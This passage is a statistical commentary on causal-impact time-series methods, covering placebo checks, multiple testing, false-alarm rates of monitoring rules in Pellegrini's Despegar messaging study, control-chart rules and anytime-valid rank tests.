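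Olteanu and colleagues checked whether the 13 attacks they studied had affected their controls. They found no visible response in the total volume of news, in tweets containing the word "news" or in Reddit posts containing "people". Reddit posts containing "breaking news" did respond, so they left that series out. The total volume of news probably held steady because it is so large. GDELT listed about 225,000 articles a day, so an attack that produced 5,000 more would have raised the total by about 2%.

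De Kock and Hovy use the same total but don't report repeating the check for their own events. A presidential election or weeks of nationwide protests could easily affect the news more than a single attack. In their second analysis, which tests whether one series helps to predict another, coverage of George Floyd and the number of people posting on r/News each predicted the other. Because the influence runs both ways, news is a risky control for the events that had the largest effects.

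### Many tests and a few false alarms

If no event had any effect, 36 independent tests would still produce at least one false alarm 84% of the time at the 5% level and 30% of the time at the 1% level. De Kock and Hovy ran two tests per event on each forum, 196 in all, so a perfectly calibrated 1% test would give about two false alarms. Corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers 1% to about 0.03% for 36 tests.

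All these corrections assume that the model's probabilities are right. To check, de Kock and Hovy moved every event three weeks earlier and ran the analysis again, with the correction. At 95%, the method found an effect on the number of Stormfront posters on seven of the 35 placebo dates, or 20%. That is also the rate at which Waken and colleagues saw CausalImpact report effects in simulated data that had none. De Kock and Hovy therefore kept to 99%, which gave these results:

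| Forum | Effects found at real events | Effects found at placebo dates |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 13 of 72 tests | 3 of 70 tests |
| r/News | 11 of 52 | 1 of 50 |
| Incels | 1 of 72 | 2 of 70 |

The placebo dates produced effects in 3.2% of tests. At that rate, about six of the 25 effects at real events would be false alarms. The evidence that Stormfront and r/News react to some events is still strong. The single effect on Incels is not evidence of a reaction, because placebo dates on that forum produced two effects.

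De Kock and Hovy attribute two of the placebo effects to a cluster of four real events between 19 and 29 May 2020. However, the placebo dates for those events run from 28 April to 8 May, and the last forecast week ends on 14 May, before the first of the four. The pandemic is a more likely cause, since it disrupted daily life in the middle of the eleven weeks used to fit the model.

The 2018 study used a more lenient threshold, counting a change in a term as an effect if the 90% interval excluded zero, and it involved many more tests. Its 825 Twitter terms and 13 attacks give over 10,000 combinations, of which about 1,000 would pass by chance if the intervals were accurate (somewhat fewer after the removal of rare terms). Olteanu and colleagues mostly report averages over categories of terms, where isolated false alarms matter less. But the terms in a category tend to rise and fall together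 after an attack, so 200 terms provide far less information than 200 independent terms would.

Its percentages are also hard to compare with the later ones. Some terms were so rare that the forecast could fall below zero, so Olteanu and colleagues added 1,000 to every daily count. If a term rises from 30 messages a day to 60, the increase is 100%, but it becomes 2.9% after adding 1,000 to both counts. They estimated that hate speech against Muslims rose by about 3% after Islamist attacks, but the use of individual terms may have risen much more.

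### An alarm for failing messages

A company that changes its software wants to know within days whether the change has broken something. Pellegrini (2026), in *Sensitivity and Early Detection of Bayesian Causal Impact Models for Marketing Interventions*, tested how soon CausalImpact could detect such a problem for Despegar, an online travel company. Despegar automatically messages customers who reach the payment step for a trip but don't complete the purchase. It sends about 300 of these messages a day to the customer group in the study. The controls were the number of customers who abandoned a purchase and the number of searches for the product.

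Pellegrini fitted the model to five months of data and used the sixth to simulate failures by cutting the number of messages by 10%, 20%, 30% or 50%. He made 100 data sets from the original by multiplying every series by 0.7 and adding random noise of 5% to each day.

His first rule raises an alarm when more than 40% of the days since the change lie below the lower end of the forecast interval. With 80% intervals, it raised an alarm in this share of runs:

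| Messages lost | After 5 days | After 7 days | After 10 days | After 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 55% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| 30% | 78% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 50% | 95% | 100% | 62% | 70% |

The alarm is nearly useless at seven days because it sounds in 78% of the runs in which nothing is wrong. At ten days it almost always misses a 30% loss.

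Rounding is part of the explanation. More than 40% of days means at least three days out of either five or seven, so waiting from day five to day seven adds two days that could be low without raising the number of low days required. That number rises to five at ten days and seven at fifteen.

Rounding explains why the false alarm rate rises and falls, but not how large the change is. With an accurate 80% interval, 10% of days fall below the lower end. If the days were independent, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.9% at five days, 2.6% at seven and 0.2% at ten. The observed 78% is thirty times the 2.6% expected at seven days, so several of the first seven days in that month must have been unusually low compared with the forecast.

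A weekly pattern could trigger the alarm at seven days but not at ten or fifteen. Suppose days five, six and seven of the month were the quiet days of the week and the model did not account for them. They would trigger the alarm at seven days. At ten days there would still be only three low days, two short of the required five, and at fifteen days there would be six, one short of seven. Google's manual tells users with daily data to set a seven-day season, but Pellegrini does not report doing so. His controls should follow much the same weekly pattern, though, so the dip may have been real and specific to that month.

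The rule also missed a 50% loss in 38% of runs after ten days. In those runs, at least six of the ten halved values were still inside the interval or above it, so the standard deviation of a daily forecast must be around 40% of the forecast, or the real number of messages must have been well above the forecast on those days. Single days are too noisy for a rule that checks each one separately against its interval.

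### Three days in a row

Pellegrini then tried a rule that raises an alarm after three consecutive days below the forecast. He describes it as three days of negative *cumulative* impact, but his formula uses each day's difference separately. The rule does not use the interval.

As written, this rule would raise many false alarms. If nothing has changed, each day is as likely to fall below the forecast as above it. Five independent days have 32 equally likely sequences, and 8 of them contain three low days in a row, so the chance of a false alarm is 25%. It rises to 37% for seven days, 51% for ten and 68% for fifteen. Forecast errors usually persist from one day to the next, which makes long runs even more common. Using cumulative effects instead would not help, since the first three cumulative totals are all negative 31% of the time.

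Pellegrini's results with no failure look quite different:

| | 5 days | 7 days | 10 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule as written, independent days | 25% | 37% | 51% | 68% |
| Reported, 80% intervals | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reported, 70% intervals | 0% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Reported, 60% intervals | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The reported rates change with the width of the interval, so the program cannot have applied the published rule. It probably required the whole interval for the cumulative effect to lie below zero on three days in a row. That would be a stricter and more sensible rule, but a company that implemented the published one would get a false alarm after about half of its changes if it watched each for ten days.

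The rates also stop changing after day seven, for every size of failure and every interval. Even with half the messages missing, eight more days of data triggered no additional alarms. This fits the first table, where the values were low in the first week but not afterward.

Pellegrini recommends waiting ten days and using 80% intervals. With these settings the second rule detected a 10% loss in 5% of runs, a 20% loss in 50% and a 30% loss in 95%, with no false alarms. However, all 100 runs use the same month with only a little noise added, so these rates don't show how often the rule would fail in other months. The first week of that month was already low, which made the simulated losses easier to detect. The rule would have missed more of them if the month had started with a few busy days. Pellegrini suggests repeating the test with other validation periods.

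The simulated failures also leave the controls unchanged. In reality, the messages bring customers back to the site, where some search again and abandon another purchase. If the messages stopped working, both controls would fall slightly, which would lower the forecast and make the failure look smaller than it was.

### Checking every day

Factories have long used such alarms to detect when a machine goes wrong. *What are Variables Control Charts?*, from the statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, describes a set called the Western Electric rules. One of them also looks for consecutive points on the same side of the expected value, but it requires eight. If days are independent, the chance of eight low days in a row within ten days is 0.8%, compared with 51% for three. For six it is 4.7%, but a rule requiring six cannot raise an alarm before the sixth day.

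Adding rules raises the number of false alarms. According to NIST, a chart that reacts only to points more than three standard deviations from the centre gives a false alarm about once in 371 points, while a chart that uses the full set of Western Electric rules gives one about once in 92. NIST also warns that these rates assume known limits, and that limits calculated from little data may behave quite differently.

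Checking the results every day causes a similar problem. A 95% interval contains the true effect 95% of the time if the analyst chose the day of the analysis in advance. If the analyst checks daily and stops the first time the interval excludes zero, the chance of a false alarm grows with every check. With independent errors of known size, it is 14% after five daily checks and 19% after ten.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (van Meer and Koning, 2025) proposes a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, however long the analyst monitors the data. The test uses the daily gaps between the observed values and the counterfactual, both before and after the intervention. If the intervention had no effect, these gaps should be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally probable. A new day's gap is then equally likely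 to take any rank among all the gaps so far.

The test turns these ranks into a series of fair bets. In a simple version, the analyst starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 if a new gap ranks in the lower half of all gaps so far and by 0.5 otherwise. With no effect, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches the alarm level of 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight low days in a row would raise the score to 25.6 and trigger the alarm. If a failure pushed 90% of days into the lower half, the alarm would typically come after about ten days.

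Van Meer and Koning found that their tests lose only a little power compared with a test on a date chosen in advance, and can stop earlier. They tried the tests with difference-in-differences and synthetic control, not with BSTS. Forecasts from a drifting level would cause problems because errors that persist for days are not exchangeable. Treating blocks of several days as single observations reduces the problem. Week-long blocks would also remove the weekday pattern, but an alarm could then take weeks.

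### Setting the threshold on quiet periods

An analyst has to estimate the false-alarm rates of the 99% and 80% intervals by rerunning the whole procedure on periods when nothing happened, because an interval's stated level doesn't give its false-alarm rate.

*When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) checks its estimates against earlier dates over a longer horizon. The Chinese platform Weibo launched its policy of paying users on Wednesday, 7 May 2025. The study repeated its Bayesian forecast on 19 earlier Wednesdays as placebo dates, spaced 21 days apart and all at least 90 days before the real launch. The estimated effects on the numbers of substantive annotations and active contributors were larger than on any placebo date. The estimated fall in comments was also larger than any placebo fall, but some placebo dates showed even larger rises, so the fall may have been ordinary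 variation.

With nineteen placebo dates, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, because the real date is one of twenty. The 90-day windows also overlap so much that they cover only about five separate periods. Seven-day forecast windows starting 21 days apart would not overlap, and the 19 results would be nearly independent. Short horizons allow more separate placebo tests because a year of data contains dozens of separate weeks.

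An analyst can choose the alarm rule first, then test it on quiet windows that have the same length and starting weekday as the real one. If the rule gives too many false alarms, using a wider interval or requiring a longer run of days will reduce them. Cutting the observed values in those windows by 10% or 20% shows how large a failure the rule would detect. Simulating failures in many windows rather than in one month avoids the main weakness of Pellegrini's test.

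Even so, it takes a lot of data to show that a false-alarm rate is low. If Despegar used the first two of its five months to fit the model, the other three would contain nine separate ten-day windows. A rule that raised no alarms in any of the nine could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 windows without an alarm, or more than a year and a half of data with no intervention.
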